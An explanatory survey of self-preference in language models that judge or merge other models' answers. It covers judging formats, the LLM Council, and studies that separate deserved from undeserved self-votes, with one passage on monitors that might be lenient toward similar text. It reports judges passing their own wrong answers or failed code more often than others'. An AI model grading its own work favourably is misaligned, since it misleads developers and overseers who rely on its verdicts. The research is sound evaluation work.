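# Self-preference and style homogenisation when language models evaluate or merge each other's outputs

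## How language models judge and merge each other's answers

Developers now use language models to grade, rank and combine a great deal of text written by other language models, because human raters are slow and expensive. A language model that scores answers or chooses between them is called a *judge*. Many judges show *self-preference*, meaning they favour their own answers more than the quality of those answers justifies. Some also favour answers from models that have the same developer or a similar writing style. When a model merges several answers into one, the merged text can lose the differences between them. Researchers call a loss of variety in content or style across a set of outputs *homogenisation*.

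Much of the self-preference reported in early studies shrinks when experiments control better for answer quality. Researchers have run fewer direct experiments on merging, and part of the concern about it rests on findings about judging.

### Three formats for a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with human verdicts on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other, so a model judge looked like a workable substitute for a person. Two of the judging formats described in the paper are still standard.

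In a *pairwise choice*, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better one or declares a tie. This works well when the answers are close in quality, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, from 45 pairs for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred. With a *single score*, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark. This needs fewer judgements for large sets, though the judge may miss a small difference between two good answers, and the marks can shift if a different model is the judge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) matches pairwise choice to collecting preferences and single scores to tasks where the absolute level matters, such as marking a student's proof.

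The third format is a *rubric*, a list of narrow criteria that the judge checks one at a time, often with a yes or no. *Open Rubric System* (2026) gives transparency as one reason rubrics have spread. People can read and edit a list of criteria, but not a model's general sense of quality. Many evaluations mix formats. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a test of office work such as spreadsheets and memos, judges pass or fail each submission on rubric checks, then compare it with another model's submission, once for depth of analysis and once for presentation.

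Self-preference appears differently in each format. In a pairwise comparison, the judge may choose its own answer over another model's. When the judge scores one answer at a time, any bias shows only when someone later compares the scores. With a rubric, the judge would have to favour its own answer by being too lenient about whether it meets a particular criterion.

### Where the verdicts go

Public leaderboards are the most visible use of language models as judges. The firm Artificial Analysis ranks commercial models partly on such judges' verdicts. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the pairwise verdicts in AA-Briefcase come from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards submissions from the judge's own model or family. One judge drawn from the panel decides each comparison, which spreads any favouritism across developers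 but means the other two judges cannot outvote a biased one. Another test on the same site, of short product videos, uses one Gemini judge throughout, so any Gemini entry is judged by a model from its own family.

Judges' verdicts are also used to train models. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists projects in which judges filter machine-written training examples, and others in which a model ranks its own answers and is then trained on the ranked pairs. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher numerical reward, a judge can supply the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes either using the judge's preferences to train a separate reward model or having the judge score each answer directly during training. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) covers systems in which a model serves as its own reward model.

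In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps, is trained partly on its own judgements. It compares two runs that both ended in a correct patch and picks the one with the better debugging behaviour. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of these verdicts with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement stayed mostly between about 0.6 and 0.7 on macro F1, which has a maximum of 1, and fell somewhat late in training. The trained models still kept improving on their tasks. Kimi's verdicts are only one model's judgements, so the score doesn't show which model was right when they differed.

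Monitoring calls for the same kind of verdict, since a monitor reads the record of an agent's actions and flags steps that break a rule. The judge in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) does something similar, though the aim is to improve agents rather than police them. It receives one criterion and one run, answers "satisfied", "violated" or "not applicable", and must quote the offending action word for word. Its instructions forbid it to guess whether the run eventually succeeded. Leniency in a leaderboard judge distorts the ranking, but a monitor that was lenient towards text like its own could let a fault through.

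### Selection and synthesis

There are two ways to get a single answer from several candidate answers to the same question. *Selection* means choosing one candidate and returning it unchanged. *Synthesis* means writing a new answer from several candidates. The models that write the candidates are *proposers*, and the model that performs synthesis is the *synthesiser*.

Selecting an answer requires judging the candidates, so self-preference carries over directly, and the user sees only the favoured answer. Bias would be harder to see in synthesis, because the synthesiser might take more facts from its own draft, or take facts evenly but restate them all in its own style, and there is no vote to show either choice. Synthesis can also amount to selection in practice. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that synthesised answers are often copies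 of one input. The paper also argues that selection is more practical when training a model to combine answers, because the trainer can check every candidate for correctness once, in advance, whereas each newly written answer needs a fresh check.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known design for synthesis, Mixture-of-Agents, which arranges models in layers. Models in the first layer answer the question independently, and models in each later layer read all the answers from the previous layer and write improved ones. In the last layer, a single synthesiser writes the answer that the user sees.

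In the default version, the same six models filled each layer, and one of them, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, wrote the final answer. From the second layer on, every model therefore read one of its own answers among the six it was given. Similarly, in the main test, AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote.

Commercial products have adopted both the idea and the vocabulary. The search company Perplexity has a mode called Model Council that sends one query to multiple models at once, as CIOL reported. Microsoft uses the same name for a more cautious mode of its Researcher tool, in which GPT and Claude each write a report and the user gets both in full, with a summary of where they agree and differ. In the tool's Critique mode, described in Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT writes a draft and Claude, which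 comes from a different developer, reviews and strengthens it.

### A worked example: the LLM Council

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released a program called LLM Council. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description of it as a simple web app that runs on the user's own machine. It is a good example because its models judge and merge answers in one short sequence, and anyone can read the code.

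The program first sends the user's question to every member of the council, and each model answers without access to the others' answers. VentureBeat reported that the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.

The next step is peer review. The program replaces the model names with labels such as "Response A" and "Response B" and sends all the answers to every member. Each member comments on each answer and then ranks them from best to worst. The software company VirtusLab notes in its review of the code that each model receives its own answer along with its peers'. This is the first step in which a model judges its own text. The program averages the positions each model is given, so with four members, a model's own ranking makes up a quarter of its result. A member that moved itself from third place to first would improve its average by half a place.

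Finally, a "chairman" model receives the question, the answers and the reviews, and writes the reply that the user reads. According to VentureBeat, the default chairman is Gemini 3, which is also a member of the council. The answers are no longer anonymous at this stage, because the chairman's prompt labels each one with the name of the model that wrote it. The software project Nous notes the same labelling in another repository with the same three stages. As chairman, Gemini 3 therefore reads its own answer under its own name, together with the review in which it graded that answer.

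A system can avoid having a model judge or merge its own answers by giving writing, merging and judging to different models. For example, in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a council in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 write the candidate answers, Grok 4.6 merges them and a DeepSeek model scores the result. They also removed the model names from the candidates but passed the texts on verbatim, so how much the anonymity helps depends on how much the wording reveals about which model wrote each one.

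Karpathy tried the program on chapters of a book and wrote that the models were often "surprisingly willing" to rank another model's answer above their own. They consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and put Claude last. Karpathy disagreed, finding GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferring Gemini's more condensed answers. His report is anecdotal, with one reader, one kind of task and no count of the votes. It also isn't evidence against self-preference, because a model that ranks a rival first may still have placed its own answer second when it deserved fourth.

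### Two biases that can pass for self-preference

The council may have favoured GPT-5.1 for reasons other than merit. One possible reason is *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then showing each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, since people would also struggle to tell some of these pairs apart, and the models are long out of date. However, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found order effects, to widely varying degrees, in recent judges that handle both images and text, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) is about position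 bias in rubric-based judging.

If a judge's own answer always comes first, a position bias towards the first answer looks like self-preference. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. LLM Council does not do this. It labels the answers with letters in the order of its model list and shows every reviewer the same order. Karpathy's description names GPT-5.1 first; if the model list used the same order, GPT-5.1 was "Response A" in every review. Wu and colleagues also kept one order, GPT then Gemini then Claude, for all 100 of their tasks.

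The other explanation is *length bias*, often called verbosity bias, in which a judge favours a longer answer even though the extra length adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

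Later results are mixed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred expanded answers, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter version. No single correction for length will therefore suit every judge. A wordy model that prefers long answers will favour its own work, but also that of any other wordy model, and a study that never varies length cannot distinguish this from self-preference. Karpathy's complaint about GPT-5.1 is consistent with this, though nobody measured the answers. Some leaderboards adjust for length, including AlpacaEval 2.0 in its win rates and Artificial Analysis in its scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations.

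The suspicion that judges favour their own answers dates from the same 2023 paper, in which Zheng and colleagues called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of human raters and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because they had little data and the differences were small, they declined to say whether the bias existed. They wrote that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

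## Separating self-preference from deserved preference

The raw self-preference rate, meaning how often a judge votes for its own answer, cannot establish whether the judge is biased, because a strong model should often prefer its own answers when they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had Qwen2.5-72B, a large open-weight model, compare its solutions to 500 maths problems with those of other models. It chose its own solution in 86.4% of comparisons with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, and in 15.8% of comparisons with GPT-4o. The judge and the problems were the same, so the difference came from the opponent. The high rate against Mistral-7B was mostly fair. When exactly one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B picked it 98.8% of the time.

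To exclude deserved preference, a study needs a reference label, which is an outside judgment of which answer is better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used human annotators as the standard. Later studies differ mainly in where they get this judgment.

### Tasks that a program can check

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used tasks with right and wrong answers: the 500 maths problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge from MMLU, and the short programming tasks in MBPP+, where test cases check the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

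The study reports three quantities for each judge, averaged over the opponents:

- raw self-preference rate = votes for its own answer ÷ all comparisons
- legitimate share = votes for its own answer when that answer is right ÷ all votes for its own answer
- harmful self-preference = votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong ÷ all comparisons in which it is wrong

The last two use only questions on which one answer is right and the other wrong.

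Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. They also voted for themselves more often, and most of those votes were deserved. On MATH500, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself went to a correct answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86.2% of the time. On MMLU, the figures were 84.1% and 73.5%.

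If a judge is rarely wrong, most of its votes for itself can be deserved even though it usually votes for itself when it is wrong. For example, if a judge has the right answer in 95 of 100 comparisons and votes for itself in 90 of those 95 and in four of the other five, then 90 of its 94 self-votes are deserved, about 96%, but its harmful self-preference is 80%. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference tended to rise with a model's ability, clearly on MATH500 and MMLU but only weakly on MBPP+. They interpret this as overconfidence.

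The harmful rate is based on few cases, though. A strong model seldom fails on a problem that a weak one solves, and the average gives every opponent equal weight however few such problems there are. Qwen2.5-72B's 86.2% averages five opponents at 100% with GPT-4o at 53.3% and Mistral-Small at 50%. The method also can't be used for essays, advice or summaries, which make up much of what judges read in practice.

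A more basic difficulty is that the harmful rate only counts questions the judge itself answered wrongly. If a model wrongly answered 17 to a problem, it may well get 17 again when it checks the two solutions. It would then reject a correct 19 and accept a 17 from anyone. It could therefore vote for itself because it repeated the mistake, not because it favours its own text.

### Uninvolved models as the reference

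For questions without an answer key, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took the reference label from a panel of three models that were neither judge nor contestant: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. The name refers to the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. In symbols:

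DBG = E[σ(δ + b)] − E[σ(δ)]

Here δ is the true gap in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the bonus the judge adds for its own answer. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability of winning, and E is the average over all questions. The first term is the win rate the judge gives its own answers. The second is the win rate an unbiased judge would give them, which the panel's verdicts are meant to approximate.

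The correction can change whether a model appears to favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the Llama model, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%. The panel put Qwen's win rate at 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Without the panel as a reference, the difference between the two models' judgments would look like mild self-preference by Qwen.

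Other models did favour themselves by this measure. The version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training had a DBG score of 25.6 percentage points in one pairing, while the instruction-trained version scored 0.2. Among Qwen2.5 judges, each compared with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, then used the score to test the effects of writing style and training data.

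Their conclusion about size doesn't necessarily contradict that of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. The DBG score covers all questions, including the many that a strong model wins deservedly, while harmful self-preference covers only those it loses. The DBG score also penalises judges that can't tell good answers from bad. A judge that flipped a coin would give itself a win rate of 50%, so if its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points without any favouritism.

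The size of the bonus is also hard to infer from the score. Suppose b is 0.5. When the answers are evenly matched, the bonus raises the rate at which the judge picks its own answer from 50% to 62%. When the judge's answer is better by a quality gap of 3, the same bonus raises that rate only from 95% to 97%. Scores from pairs with different gaps therefore aren't directly comparable.

The DBG score also depends on the panel's accuracy. On 100 AlpacaEval questions, the panel agreed with human annotators about the better answer 74% of the time. The overall win rates were closer, at 66% from the panel and 63% from the humans, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The panel is probably least reliable in close contests, since Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that model judges' verdicts correlated poorly with human ones when the models being compared performed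 similarly. A given bonus also changes the DBG score most in close contests.

### Regression on human ratings

When judges mark one answer at a time, there is a further complication, because a lenient judge gives high marks to everyone, itself included. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by fitting a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a score at once. Leaving out a term for answers from the judge's own model family, it is:

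judge's rating = judge's baseline + β × human rating + γ × (1 if the answer is its own, otherwise 0) + adjustment for the criterion + error

The baseline accounts for the judge's general leniency. The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows the human raters, and γ is the extra score it gives its own answers when human ratings are equal. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if humans rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

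The team collected 5,364 answers by giving nine models the same 596 questions and summarisation tasks. Three trained people rated each answer on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models rated the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than the human ratings predicted. The older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source text.

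The effects were small. Average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the bias was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was roughly 0.02, so it could still determine which of the two ranks higher. The main pattern held when the team controlled for length, changed the form of the regression or replaced the human ratings with those of uninvolved models.

The method's main weakness is noise in the human ratings. Their average Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. It looks low partly because most answers received high marks; all three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time. Even so, if the ratings miss some of the real quality of a good model's answers, the regression includes the judge's justified extra marks in γ, which can make deserved credit look like bias. The method also assumes that humans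 and judges otherwise have the same tastes, for example in style.

A later framework, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, jointly estimates model performance and judge biases. Neither approach compares how a judge treats its own bad answers with how it treats equally bad answers by others.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, started from the same subtraction as the DBG score:

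bias = raw self-preference rate − true win rate

They then split it by whether the judge's answer was really the better one. If w is the true win rate, h the rate at which the judge votes for itself when its answer is worse, and m the rate when its answer is better, then:

bias = (1 − w) × h − w × (1 − m)

The first part is *unearned credit*, from votes for answers that should have lost. The second is *unrecognised merit*, from votes the judge should have given itself but didn't. The rate h measures harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues calculated these rates from the probability the judge assigned to each verdict, averaged over both orders of the answers, so a vote counts for less when the judge gave it a lower probability.

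Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 60% of the time, and it votes for itself at a rate of 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. Its raw self-preference rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which exceeds the deserved rate of 0.60 by a bias of 0.14. This bias equals the share of votes it wrongly gives itself (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20) minus the share it wrongly withholds from itself (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06).

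The subtraction can hide a problem. If the same judge recognised its better answers only two-thirds of the time, unrecognised merit would also be 0.20 and the bias would be zero, but the judge would still vote for itself in half of the cases it should lose. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrated on harmful self-preference. They also argued that h needs its own correction, because a judge tends to evaluate answers poorly on questions it couldn't answer well itself.

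### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Their control replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and leaves everything else in place. It works as follows:

1. Find a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, according to the reference label.
2. Find other models whose answers to that question also lost to the opponent's.
3. Have the judge compare each of these matched answers with the opponent's answer, and average the probability of a vote for the matched answer.
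4. Subtract that average from the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.

The average difference over all such questions is the excess that authorship might explain. A one-sided test then checks whether this average is above zero.

In the example, the judge voted for its own worse answer at a rate of 0.50. If it votes for other models' worse answers at a rate of 0.45, only 0.05 is excess. Of the 0.20 in unearned credit, 0.18 would have gone to any comparably bad answer, and 0.02 depends on the answer being the judge's own.

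This changes what a developer should fix. If a judge favours bad answers regardless of who wrote them, it needs to get better at the task, and hiding the authors' names would do little to help.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the experiments of both Chen teams, the news summaries of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, and a reading-comprehension study by Mahbub and Feng. They tested 37,448 pairs, using 16 models and nine datasets. About 10% of the measured harmful self-preference remained above the control. The table shows some of the results. The last column is in percentage points, and a negative value means the judge favoured other models' inferior answers over its own.

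| Judge | Task | Judge's inferior answers | Votes for own inferior answer | Excess over matched answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
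| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4 | XSum summaries | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the very high DBG score, voted for inferior answers on AlpacaEval about half the time whether or not it had written them, so under the control its apparent bias is due to poor judgement. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest uncontrolled rate of the eight judges on that dataset but the second-highest excess. A developer who relied on the uncontrolled rates would therefore have worried about the 0.5B model instead of the 32B model.

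The excess is largest among the bigger models. On MMLU, it rose steadily with size for Qwen2.5 judges, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Seven of the 11 judges had a statistically significant excess on MMLU, compared with two of 11 on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues found this surprising for a multiple-choice test. They suggested, but did not test, that judges might respond to a persuasive style they had learned in training.

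The control greatly reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Across all tasks, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset kept a significant excess, compared with about three expected by chance.

### Checking the 89.6% figure

The figure most likely to be quoted from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is 89.6%, but the paper and its conference page describe it in three different ways. In the introduction, Roytburg and colleagues write that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. In the abstract, they write that 51% of examples stay significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". Read literally, that means nearly all of the effect survives. In the lay summary on the conference page, 89.6% is instead the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference.

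The main results table supports the introduction. It gives the percentage by which the control reduces harmful self-preference for each judge and dataset. These reductions average 89.6% over the 50 rows that don't involve news summaries. Including the four summary rows, where the results are negative, raises the average to 93.5%.

This average gives every row the same weight, whether the row is based on 20 answers or more than 2,000. It also counts a negative excess as a reduction of more than 100%, so negative results for some judges offset positive ones for others. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. If the rates themselves are averaged across the same 50 rows, they fall from 38.8% to an excess of 4.8 points, about 12% of the original rate. "Roughly a tenth" is therefore a fair description of the average but a poor guide to any single judge.

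Some smaller figures in the text also disagree with the table. To show how the control changes the ranking of judges on AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B began with the highest rate, 49%, and ended with the second lowest, 3.2%. In the table, its rate falls from 39.1% to 6.8%, near the middle of the group both times. The appendix, which lists each opponent separately, matches the table. The ranking does change, but Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-32B are better examples. For MATH500, the text reports five judges with an excess at or below zero, while the table shows seven.

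### Uncertainty and reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether judges vote more or less confidently when one of the answers is their own. They measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for a vote split 50–50 and 0 for a fully confident vote. For questions the judge had got wrong, they compared its average entropy when judging its own answer with its average when judging a matched one. The two averages had a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges were more uncertain on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right.

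This is consistent with hard questions producing unreliable votes, but it is weak evidence against self-preference because entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favours. The entropy is the same when a judge gives its own bad answer a 70% chance as when it gives another model's bad answer a 30% chance. In the worked example, votes of 0.50 and 0.45 differ in entropy by less than 0.01 bits.

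The other test concerned chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that this lowered harmful self-preference. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3%, and a version of the model trained for long reasoning had a rate of 17.0%. Qwen2.5-32B's rate fell less with ordinary reasoning, from 71.0% to 56.2%, and was 34.6% with the long-reasoning version.

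With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues called the benefit of reasoning inconsistent. On MATH500, the excess over matched answers rose with reasoning from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers also described a rise on MMLU, but their tables show it only in the uncontrolled rates, which went up for four of the five judges. The excess fell for all five, for example from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Across the three checkable tasks, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases.

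The results with and without reasoning are based on very different numbers of wrong answers, such as 148 and 29 for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, so small differences between them are weak evidence. Still, the results in the tables are more favourable to chain-of-thought reasoning than the paper's summary of them.

### Whether the matched answers are equally bad

The control assumes that the judge's answer and the matched answer are about equally good. But the reference label guarantees only that both lost to the same opponent, and one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. The control subtracts too much if the matched answers are better than the judge's own, because the judge then has a good reason to vote for them more often, and too little if they are worse.

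This could explain the negative results for GPT-4. Its matched summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all large models released after GPT-4. These summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both GPT-4's summary and the matched one lost to the opponent's. In that case, a difference of −17.8 or −22.8 points would reflect the quality of the summaries rather than a GPT-4 bias against its own. The reference labels for the summaries came from another model, GPT-5, which adds another source of error.

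In one check of the matching, Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's overall win rate had a correlation of 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its matched answers, so strong judges were generally matched with strong models. They also found that leaving out matched answers from the judge's own model family made little difference. If a judge favoured those answers too, that would raise the control and hide part of its self-preference.

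Roytburg and colleagues also tried two stricter rules on the checkable tasks. One accepted only matched answers with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, which comes closest to testing whether the judge is just repeating its mistake. The other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They report that the results were consistent and that the sign changed for only two judges. In their table, the sign changes for four of the 11 judges under at least one of the stricter rules, although all four values are fairly close to zero.

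The large Qwen models' excess stays positive under both rules. Averaged over the three tasks, Qwen2.5-32B's excess is about 12 points with both the original matching and the same-wrong-answer rule. It drops to about 4 points, no larger than its standard error, when the matched answers come from the two closest models. Qwen2.5-72B's excess falls from about 13 points with the original matching to about 8 under either rule. It is the only judge whose excess is more than two standard errors above zero under the two-closest-models rule.

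Equal quality is hardest to establish for open-ended tasks, where there is no wrong answer to match and the reference label shows only which response won. For these tasks, Roytburg and colleagues suggest using rubrics to show how far each response falls short and on which criteria.

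## How strong the bias is across models, tasks and scoring formats

With matched answers as a control, self-preference was small on average but large for some judges. Results for newer models vary just as much. Some strongly favour their own answers, others show no clear preference, and some mark their own answers down. The studies control for quality in different ways and report the bias in different units, so their results can't be put on one scale.

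### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared each judge's answers only with answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. Each judge then saw between 1,004 and 1,396 pairs containing one of its own answers. A vote counted only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders. The measure is:

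bias = rate of votes for its own answer − baseline rate

The baseline comes from equal pairs in which both answers are by other models. One answer in each pair is designated in advance, and the baseline is how often the judge picks it.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias either way. The average bias is less than 2 points, but few of the models are close to it.

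Yang and colleagues also checked whether each judge could recognise a clearly better answer, using 100 pairs with a score gap of at least 2.5. Thirteen judges were right at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three were within 8 points either way. LongCat had the highest accuracy, at 87%, and the largest bias. A judge that does well on clear cases can still be unfair in close ones. The paper calls the six that favoured themselves "Machiavellian judges", but the experiment measured only their votes, not whether they were acting strategically.

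Subtracting the baseline also fails to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. Their baseline includes each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the effect of such a taste on the baseline cancels out. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would pick its own answer 100% of the time against a baseline of 50%. Its measured bias would be 50 points, even if authorship had no effect on its verdicts. The subtraction does correct for judges whose verdict changes with the order of the answers.

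The equal-quality labels are approximate too. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. Three human experts agreed with the labels on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample the researchers had deliberately made difficult. The paper also breaks the bias down by type of task, but its tables give two different values, 0.86 and 0.336, for one Qwen model's bias on text generation.

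### Yes-or-no criteria

A rubric's narrow criteria might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges. Two of their three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench, the researchers took 177 programming problems and turned each of 5,685 hidden tests into a criterion. Their measure compares how often a judge wrongly passes an answer that fails a criterion:

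ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of other models' failures that it passes

The "other models" exclude the judge's own family, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives some of the results, including those for the third benchmark, HealthBench, which has no answer key.

| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
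|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | LiveCodeBench | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
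| Llama 4 Maverick | HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.7 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio is based on 32 failures, 7 of which it wrongly passed. The evidence is stronger on LiveCodeBench, where most judges significantly favoured themselves.

The ratio can be misleading without the underlying rates. Gemma 3 4B looks fair on IFEval because it passes nearly all failed answers, regardless of which model wrote them. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B has a much higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick, but Llama has the larger gap in percentage points. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high largely because it rarely passes other models' failures, though its gap of 36 points is also the largest of any judge. Its 128 wrong passes for its own answers would add about 2.3 points to its pass rate on the 5,685 tests. Its wrong passes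 for models outside its family would add about 0.4 points to each model's pass rate.

GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot because a strong programmer makes subtler mistakes, so Pombal and colleagues compared it with models of similar ability on tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3-235B's. These comparisons use only 209 and 247 tests, so the uncertainty is wide, but both ratios are clearly above 1. Differences between the tests can't explain the results, but differences between the mistakes still could, since GPT-5 may repeat its own misreading of a problem when it checks the program.

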